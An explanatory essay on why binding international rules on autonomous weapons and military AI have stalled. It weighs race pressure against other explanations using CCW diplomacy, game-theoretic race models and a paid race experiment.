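# Race dynamics and political pressure as obstacles to binding rules on military AI

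## What binding rules on military AI would be, and why competition is said to block them

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from predicting when an engine will need repair to choosing what a missile hits. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss legal limits on one part of it, weapons that pick their own targets, but they have not agreed on any. In November 2026 they settled for two more years of talks with no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Many people blame competition, arguing that no government will restrict itself while a rival may be building the same weapon. Competition is a plausible cause, but several others would produce the same deadlock.

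### What the rules would cover

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its users probably will not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an appeal for new rules by the International Committee of the Red Cross. A targeting aid sifts sensor data and proposes targets, but a person decides whether to strike. Command systems help officers follow a battle, plan and pass on orders, and here governments worry most about AI in the chain that controls nuclear weapons. Much other military AI, such as maintenance forecasting, has no role in targeting.

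A treaty banning all military AI would be unworkable. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likens a "no AI" pledge to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have said whether such a pledge covered a civilian railway that also carried troops. States of that era did try to limit specific industrial products, including submarines, aircraft and poison gas, with mixed success. The study concludes that limits on specific military uses of AI are possible even though a general ban is not.

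Autonomous weapons have drawn most of the treaty work because a rule can name what they do, which is select and attack targets, and because a forum for weapons of doubtful legality already existed. Governments have mostly handled the wider subject through UN General Assembly resolutions, which are not legally binding. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted one on AI in the military domain by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. A text demanding human control of nuclear command divided states more sharply. The United Nations recorded 118 votes for it, 44 abstentions and 9 votes against, including those of the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom.

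### Treaties, declarations and the consensus rule

A binding rule is a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. A political declaration states what governments intend or think is right, and a government can go back on it without breaking the law.

CNAS found that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on whether states kept it. States broke treaties on gas in the First World War and on the bombing of undefended cities in the Second, but they have largely kept to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 1985 that restricts exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. CNAS attributes restraint in wartime mainly to fear of retaliation, and says a formal text helps mainly by making clear what each side may do. Supporters of a treaty expect more from it. In September 2026 New Zealand's delegate told a preparatory meeting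 that a binding instrument would last, set common standards and strengthen compliance with the law of war. These remarks and those of other delegates below come from an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and which now has 128 parties. The convention is a frame, and the rules on particular weapons sit in five protocols. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn goes through them in turn:

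- Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, which states tightened in 1996, restricts mines and booby-traps.
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind permanently.
- Protocol V deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

The treaty that campaigners want would be a sixth protocol. States adopted the most recent one in 2003.

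The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts is responsible for drafting. The parties set it up in 2016 after three years of informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2023 its task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group delivered the elements in September 2026, and Panama's delegate pointed out a week later that they are not law.

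Under the consensus rule, a CCW decision needs the agreement of every party, so one state can block it. The rule applies when the experts adopt their text and again when the parties decide what the experts should do next. One state cannot block a decision in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported for the pro-treaty group Lex International that 163 states voted there on 29 October 2026 for moving to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained.

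The veto lets a state stop the others from making a rule in that forum. A state does not need it to avoid unwanted obligations, since it can decline to join a protocol it dislikes. The other states can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did when the CCW would not go beyond restrictions; their separate treaty dates from 1997. However, the states that matter most may not join. Singapore's delegate said in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building and using these weapons would hardly count as effective.

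### The race argument

The argument that competition blocks binding rules has four steps.

1. A weapon may give its owner an advantage, and a rival may get it first.
2. A government that holds back while the rival goes ahead ends up weaker, so restraint is costly.
3. Governments on each side see this, and each refuses a rule, or signs one and cheats.
4. States therefore agree on no rule, or the rule they agree on collapses.

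Race pressure is the incentive to keep developing or deploying a weapon because a rival may do so first. First-mover advantage is the gain from doing so before the rival.

The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that restraint puts a state at a disadvantage to the claim that states will therefore refuse a binding rule. A state that holds back alone may fall behind, but under a treaty its rivals would hold back too, and two governments that both dread an expensive contest have good reason to accept one. According to CNAS, the wish to avoid a costly naval race was a main motive for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The ICRC likewise cites an "arms race" in autonomous weapons as a reason for new rules. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain why states would refuse them.

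Either distrust or ambition would be enough to block binding rules on military AI. A government might prefer mutual restraint but still refuse because it expects the other side to cheat. A government that expects to win the race may prefer its lead to any equal limit, however well inspectors could police it. Better ways to check compliance would reassure the distrustful government but not persuade the ambitious one.

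Some governments may want the weapon whatever their rivals do, because it saves soldiers' lives or works well against insurgents. These governments are motivated by the weapon's military value rather than by a race. The two motives can be told apart by asking whether a government would give the weapon up if its rivals verifiably did the same.

The race argument often comes with the claim that limits are easier to agree on before a weapon matures. Nunn supports this claim with the CCW's protocols, contrasting the early ban on blinding lasers with the long struggle over mines that armies already owned. CNAS thinks acting early can both help and hinder agreement. Before deployment, no army depends on the weapon and no office inside the ministry exists to defend it. But nobody yet knows how useful or horrible the weapon will be, and a government may be reluctant to give up something that could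 prove decisive.

### Rivalry between states, between firms, and pressure at home

People who talk of an AI arms race often conflate three kinds of pressure. The four steps describe one of them, rivalry between states over security.

A firm that declines to build a certain weapon may lose the contract to a competitor, so each firm has a reason not to hold back alone. A government can largely solve this problem among its own suppliers with a law that covers them all. Commercial rivalry therefore blocks an international rule only indirectly, when firms persuade their government to oppose it or when the government fears that foreign suppliers will overtake its own.

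Leaders also compete for office. If a president signs a limit, opponents can call it weakness, and the armed services may lobby for a programme they have built plans around. This can happen even when the foreign threat is slight, as long as voters or legislators believe in it. Domestic politics can also push towards a treaty, as it did when campaigners took up landmines, but the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work CNAS summarises, judged the influence of advocacy and public opinion on weapons bans "far from decisive".

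### Other reasons talks might fail

Governments that oppose a treaty seldom cite a race as their reason. Russia's delegate, for example, said in September that international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, fully applies to these weapons, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause needless suffering. Supporters of a treaty answer that governments interpret these general rules differently when a machine makes the choice, and Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

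Disputed definitions are another obstacle. The American delegate said that an agreed description of autonomous weapons had "long eluded us", partly because the technology kept changing and a description could easily cover too much or too little. A badly worded definition can cause lasting disputes. Protocol III covers weapons "primarily designed" to burn, and governments have argued ever since about whether that includes munitions that burn people but have another main purpose.

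Another obstacle is verification, which means checking that other states are keeping an agreement. An autonomous missile can look the same as one that a person guides, because the difference is in the software. Inspectors could examine the code, but they might learn the weapon's weaknesses, and the owner could install a new version after they left. CNAS suggests ways around this, such as limiting features that outsiders can see. For example, a ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on only the autonomous ones. Agreements can also survive with weak verification. Neither the 1925 ban on the use of gas nor the CCW has a formal inspection system.

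The last explanation on the list, the consensus rule, differs from the others because it covers only how a few states can defeat a large majority. Their motive for doing so could be race pressure, legal conviction or simply attachment to the weapon.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation leads one to expect something different from governments.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
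|---|---|---|
| Race pressure from distrust | States under the strongest military threat refuse, but soften if rivals accept and checking improves | Threatened states ask for the rule |
| Race pressure from ambition | States in the lead refuse even a rule they could verify; states behind want one | Leaders propose equal limits |
| Military value without a race | Owners refuse whatever their rivals do | Owners give the weapon up once rivals do |
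| Existing law is enough | Objectors accept a text that restates the law | Objectors resist the restatement too |
| Disputed definitions | Resistance fades once states agree on a definition | Resistance outlasts the agreement |
| Weak verification | States accept limits on what outsiders can see and reject limits on software | States reject both, or accept rules nobody can check |
| The veto | A forum with majority voting produces a treaty that the capable states join | The capable states stay out |

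Disagreement over definitions looks like the weakest of these as a full explanation of the 2026 deadlock. The expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September, and both Washington and Moscow welcomed its report. Løvold (2026) reported from the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that two months later Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate". Definitions may still explain part of the earlier delay.

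Threatened states do not all take the same position. India and Pakistan face each other across one of the world's most dangerous borders, yet India asked for more time to deliberate, saying that states "inhabit different security realities", while Pakistan told the November conference that its credibility depended on a single decision. A state that is behind has more to gain from a limit than one that is ahead, so a fair test of whether competition blocks rules has to consider a state's place in the race as well as the threat it faces. Some evidence suggests that opposition is concentrated among the states most engaged in the subject. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by a group allied with the treaty campaign, lists 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. Of the 26 states that spoke most at the expert group's March session,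 eight opposed one, thirteen supported it and five had not declared a position. But supporters outnumbered opponents even in that group, and speaking often is a poor measure of military strength. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, notes that the states calling for negotiations in 2025 included some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

The United States backed the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed it in 2025. Its rivalry with China and Russia was intense in both years, but the administration in Washington had changed. This suggests that domestic politics played a large part in the switch, although a new administration may also judge the same rivals differently.

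Public statements are weaker evidence than conduct, since a government that fears a rival or hopes to outrun one can always say that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate called new restrictions unnecessary in a speech that also mentioned the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons. He presented these advantages as humanitarian, a way to reduce the harm of war, but a government that simply wanted the weapons could have said the same.

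## What models of races predict

It is hard to tell from speeches why a government refuses a rule, but game theorists can work out how a government with a given motive would be expected to behave. They assign each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a player values it, and then look for a Nash equilibrium, a stable combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Most recent race models concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so their results apply to weapons only where the payoffs are similar.

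### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and security dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states each decide whether to race for a weapon or hold back. Each cell lists the row state's payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. The payoffs assume that governments value a weapon most when the other side lacks it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, includes a scenario with this structure in which a defence minister must choose between a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons and faster development against the country's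 main rival. The scenario is fictional, so it is not evidence that real ministers rank the outcomes this way.

The stag hunt differs in one number. A state that races alone gets 2, which is less than it would get from mutual restraint.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each state now wants to do whatever its rival does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back too. The payoffs represent governments that would find the weapon costly or dangerous even if they alone had it, and that build it out of fear.

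Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Such a race could start a war, produce a machine that nobody controls, or give a few people overwhelming power at home, so even the winner might regret it. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0 (two entries in their printed table appear to be swapped). With those values, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough. By contrast, they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are nearly indistinguishable. They suggest separate agreements for systems such as autonomous drones.

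The security dilemma explains how states with peaceful aims can end up racing. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis applied the term to policies that make one state safer but tend to make others less safe. He argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. In the stag hunt, the first condition corresponds to a higher payoff for holding back alone, and raising that payoff by itself makes cooperation more likely.

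| Situation | Payoff for holding back alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is easy, and a state that falls behind may lose a war | −7 | 89% |
| The stag hunt above | 0 | 50% |
| Defence is easy, and falling behind costs little | 0.8 | 17% |

If each government thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back, both race in the top row and hold back in the other two, even though their aims don't change from row to row.

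Autonomous weapons do not meet the last of Jervis's conditions well, since the same drone can defend a border or attack across it. The balance of forces is also hard to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead, and each may then prepare for the worst case.

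An ambitious government, one that would rather have the lead it expects than any equal limit, prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock, which is different from the situations above.

### Why slow detection undoes restraint

States deal with each other year after year, so a government considering cheating has to think about how its rival will respond later. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end, and each holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, after which it races permanently.

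The result depends on the discount factor, d, which is how much a government values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. A government that expects to lose office or go to war soon has a low d.

A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 a round for k rounds, until its rival finds out, and 1 a round from then on. That is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

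d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Rounds before the rival finds out (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Slow detection undermines restraint because the gains from cheating come first and the punishment comes late, when it counts for less. If a round is a year and d is 0.8, restraint holds only if cheating is detected within three years. A bigger first-mover advantage also makes restraint harder to sustain. If the payoff from cheating alone is 9 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 0.75, and with detection after four rounds d must be at least 0.93.

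The condition covers only the temptation to cheat, so it leaves out the payoff for being cheated, 0. That payoff still matters to a state deciding whether to sign, because if its rival cheats, slower detection means more rounds at 0. Mutual racing also remains stable at any value of d, so patience and quick detection make an agreement possible but do not guarantee one.

The calculation optimistically assumes that once the victim discovers the cheating, the two sides race on equal terms and get a payoff of 1 each. If several rounds of secret work gave the cheater a lead that the victim could not close, retaliation would be a much weaker threat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares possible AI agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning.

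*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a leading country would have to respond if a follower six months behind cheated on a pause in the most advanced AI. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, a follower that resumed a year later would need only 8.6 months, and one that resumed after two years would need 5.7, even though the visible gap between the countries would be the same. A leader that took ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

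In Gan's model, an agreement lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. At the start, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it, because it would lose the gains from cooperation if caught. As the time to respond shrinks, more intensive monitoring is needed, and in the main example the cost becomes too high after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement until at least month 31.8, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

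Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, those two countries could not start an agreement. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, and the costs exclude the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets. The mechanism probably also applies to autonomous weapons. Under a ban, companies would keep improving civilian drones and the software that steers them, so a state that decided to break out would have less and less left to do.

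### How competition erodes safety

A state that races still has to decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied that decision in a model with five parts:

- **Capability.** Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners helps little.
- **Safety.** Each team chooses a safety level s between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with a payoff of 0.
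- **Enmity.** If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Number of teams**, n.
- **Information.** Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The trade-off is simplest when no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more, and they choose complete safety once μ reaches en.

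The other two cases follow from similar reasoning. In the table, a stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)a) if μ < a; otherwise a^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

Putting numbers into these formulas shows how much information matters.

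| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams (e), so the leader takes more risk in a closer race. Making capabilities public is usually more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. The third row is an exception because enmity is fairly low and skill counts for little.

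This result does not apply directly to inspections, because the model contains no agreement to inspect. The information in the model concerns a rival's strength, while inspectors mainly check whether a rival is complying. These kinds of information overlap in practice, since an inspector who counts drones also learns how many the rival has. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust where teams need an agreement.

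The result also bears on whether limits are easier to agree on before a weapon matures. Teams in the model take the most care before anyone knows who is ahead, but they are not necessarily more willing to sign an agreement then. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to the same model, under which firms pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which works like a reduction in enmity. If firms pledge half the prize and see the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by more than a third. Firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. Once everyone's capability is public, firms would often accept a wider range of pledges than before a leader emerged, so waiting does not necessarily make agreement harder.

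Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize. That is reasonable for profits, but a state that gained control of the air through autonomous aircraft could hardly share that control with its rival.

### When a safety rule helps or harms

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a multi-round race to find out when a regulator should step in. Developers share a modest benefit in every round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, v, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. They may also be found out in any round and lose that round's benefit.

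The simulation had a population of 100 developers. Some always worked safely, some never did, and others began safely and then copied their opponent's last move. Developers were assumed to imitate those who were doing better, which may not hold in a real race.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe developers share the prize equally. Two unsafe developers also share it equally and reach it v times as fast, but each loses its half with probability p. Safety is better for the group if v(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/v.

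What spreads by imitation is another matter. Suppose a developer meets one safe opponent and one unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize from the first and half from the second, while a safe developer wins only half a prize in all. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if 3v(1 − p) is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

| Chance of a setback | What spreads | What is best for the group | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
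|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Harmful, since it slows useful progress |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Little or none |

With more than two competitors the middle zone grows, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the others.

In a long race, the final prize is so distant that the benefits of each round dominate, and safe conduct can spread even when the group would do better by taking risks. In one setting of the model, the benefit is 4, the cost of safety is 1 and unsafe developers face a 50% chance of being found out each round. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn an average of 1.5 each before any setback. Taking risks is therefore better for the group whenever the chance of a setback is below one in three, yet safe conduct still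 spreads, and a stricter safety rule would only add to the excess caution.

The results also depend on which developers compete with each other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks in which a few developers had very many connections and most had few. This greatly reduced both unsafe work and the need for regulation, whereas arranging the developers on a regular grid made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of well-connected developers.

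The advice from this work fits a government supervising its own contractors better than it fits a treaty, because no regulator above states can punish unsafe conduct. Han and colleagues also leave civilians killed by an unreliable weapon out of their measure of welfare. They average the developers' payoffs, and even when they let a setback spread, it spreads to other competitors. A conclusion that risk-taking benefits "the group" is therefore no reason to relax safety rules for weapons.

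### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In all of these models, a disaster is never worse for a state than the worst case of a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that restriction in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and asked whether two selfish states might stop developing superintelligence.

Each state either races or pauses. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winning state raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, in which case both states lose C. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win. The parameter σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, a state with a small advantage in speed is almost certain to win.

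A state keeps to a joint pause if:

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−g)) × P − 1

Here s is the probability that a racing winner keeps control, 0.85, and g = (1 − s)/σ is the boost from racing. P is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. A state pauses even while its rival races if:

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(g) − 1) × P − 1

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where either a joint pause or a joint race is stable. Above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. The thresholds move as conditions change:

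| Conditions | C at which a joint pause becomes stable | C at which a joint race stops being stable |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state ahead, with an 88% chance of winning if both pause | 3.6 | 1.4 |

More uncertainty makes a pause easier, which favours acting early, before states know what the technology will take to develop. In the last row, when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the state behind races, because a reckless sprint is its only real chance of winning. In this model, a sufficiently frightening technology reverses the roles people often expect, in which leaders resist limits and laggards ask for them.

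A binding rule makes a difference mainly in the stag hunt, where an agreement could give each state the confidence it needs that the other will hold back too. If the incentive to race is stronger than that, states would refuse the rule or break it, and if it is weaker, they would hold back without one. In a RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that adding a shared existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

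No one knows whether any government puts C as high as 1.6. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. These show that people take the danger seriously, but not that any government fears it more than it wants to win. The model also has just two states, which choose once, and it leaves out elections. Roussel and colleagues concede that a governing party trying to keep power may favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest.

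### Winner, prize and shared disaster in military AI

A race to superintelligence might have a single winner. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if capability leapt suddenly and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up. Rendall and colleagues report doubts that even superintelligence would be decisive, since rivals might find countermeasures or steal the technology. Autonomous weapons fit the gradual case far better. Several states can own them at once, copy each other's designs and develop defences, so no state wins outright. That lowers the advantage of being ahead and should make restraint easier.

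However, an army benefits from each improvement as soon as it reaches the field, much as developers collect a benefit in every round of a long race. A country at war may care far more about this year's gain than about a stable balance in ten years. Such a country has a low discount factor in the repeated game, so even quick detection of violations may not keep it to an agreement.

Weapons and superintelligence differ most in who a disaster would harm. Bova and colleagues note that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hits every competitor equally. When an autonomous drone picks the wrong target, the main victims are the people it hits, and neither defence ministry loses what it has gained. Without a shared disaster, racing is the better choice in Roussel and colleagues' model for any state that puts some value on winning. If racing also costs money, the two states again face a prisoner's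 dilemma, where restraint depends on repeated interaction and quick detection of racing.

Autonomous weapons could still cause a disaster for both sides if machines on a tense border fired on each other and started a war that neither government wanted. Governments that take this risk seriously face a situation closer to the stag hunt than governments that think their commanders could contain such an incident. Two governments with the same weapons may differ on this.

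Using AI to control nuclear weapons comes much closer to meeting the conditions for mutual restraint. An accidental launch could destroy both countries, and a state gains little by being the first to hand the decision to a machine. However, Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have given assurances that people will stay in control, yet the United States and Russia opposed the UN text demanding this. If they intend to keep people in control anyway, race pressure is a poor explanation for their votes. A state that would hold back without a rule also has little to gain from making its promise binding.

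## What people do in race experiments and say in surveys

Real people may not calculate as the players in these models do, and voters may rank the outcomes differently. There is evidence on how people play from a recent experiment with paid players, and on what voters prefer from more than a decade of opinion surveys.

### A race for small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the race model of Han and colleagues into an online game for pairs of strangers. Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points that round, whatever the rival did.

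| Points for a player who chooses | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players won 50 each. Players also received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work.

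Playing Unsafe could hurt a player only at the end of the race, when a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance. Tied players also faced this risk, but losers did not.

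### What raising the cost of recklessness should do

The table gives the expected points from a race of average length, assuming for simplicity that each player picks one action and sticks to it throughout. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how confident a player must be that the rival will play Safe before it is worthwhile to do the same.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Confidence needed to play Safe |
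|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Safe never pays |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 3% |

Two thresholds follow, where p is the maximum risk. Mutual Safe play is stable if neither player gains by switching to Unsafe:

59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515

Mutual Unsafe play is stable if neither player gains by switching to Safe:

68 × (1 − p) ≥ 5.4, or p ≤ 0.921

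Below a maximum risk of 0.515, making recklessness more dangerous does not make restraint stable. Between 0.515 and 0.921 the race is a stag hunt, and two reckless players can stay stuck even though both would do far better playing Safe. At a maximum risk of 0.9, they expect 6.8 points each instead of 59, yet a player who slows down alone gets only 5.4. The danger is enough to make players slow down without trusting each other only above 0.921. A higher penalty still helps between the two thresholds, because each side then needs less confidence in the other.

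These thresholds hold only if players never react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players can use these strategies, playing Safe in every round is not stable at any of the three risk levels. A rival can play Unsafe once, copy Safe moves from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that rival's chance of a setback is under 7%. The rival keeps its lead because a player who always chooses Safe never copies the Unsafe move, which would win back the half step in the next round.

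With all four strategies available, Unsafe play is the equilibrium at 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only stable strategy is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a reckless rival, the copier stays half a step behind, loses the race and so avoids the setback. That part of the strategy's appeal is specific to this game, because a state that lost an arms race would not usually feel that losing had spared it anything.

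### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, made by 338 participants in 172 pairs. South Africans made up 44% of the participants and Poles 11%.

Both of their preregistered predictions failed. They expected more Safe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the average share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how those players behaved, but it did not. The 10% group, which they added after seeing that behaviour differed from their model, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more than in the other groups when comparing players' averages, but not in the regressions.

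People therefore responded to danger much less than the theory implies. Raising the danger from 60% to 90% should have cut the confidence needed to play Safe from 68% to 3%, but it had no measurable effect. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduce the general pattern with a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation, but the version that fits best includes a lot of random behaviour.

The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe) were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just played Unsafe as when the rival had just played Safe. After a round in which both had played Safe, the odds were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

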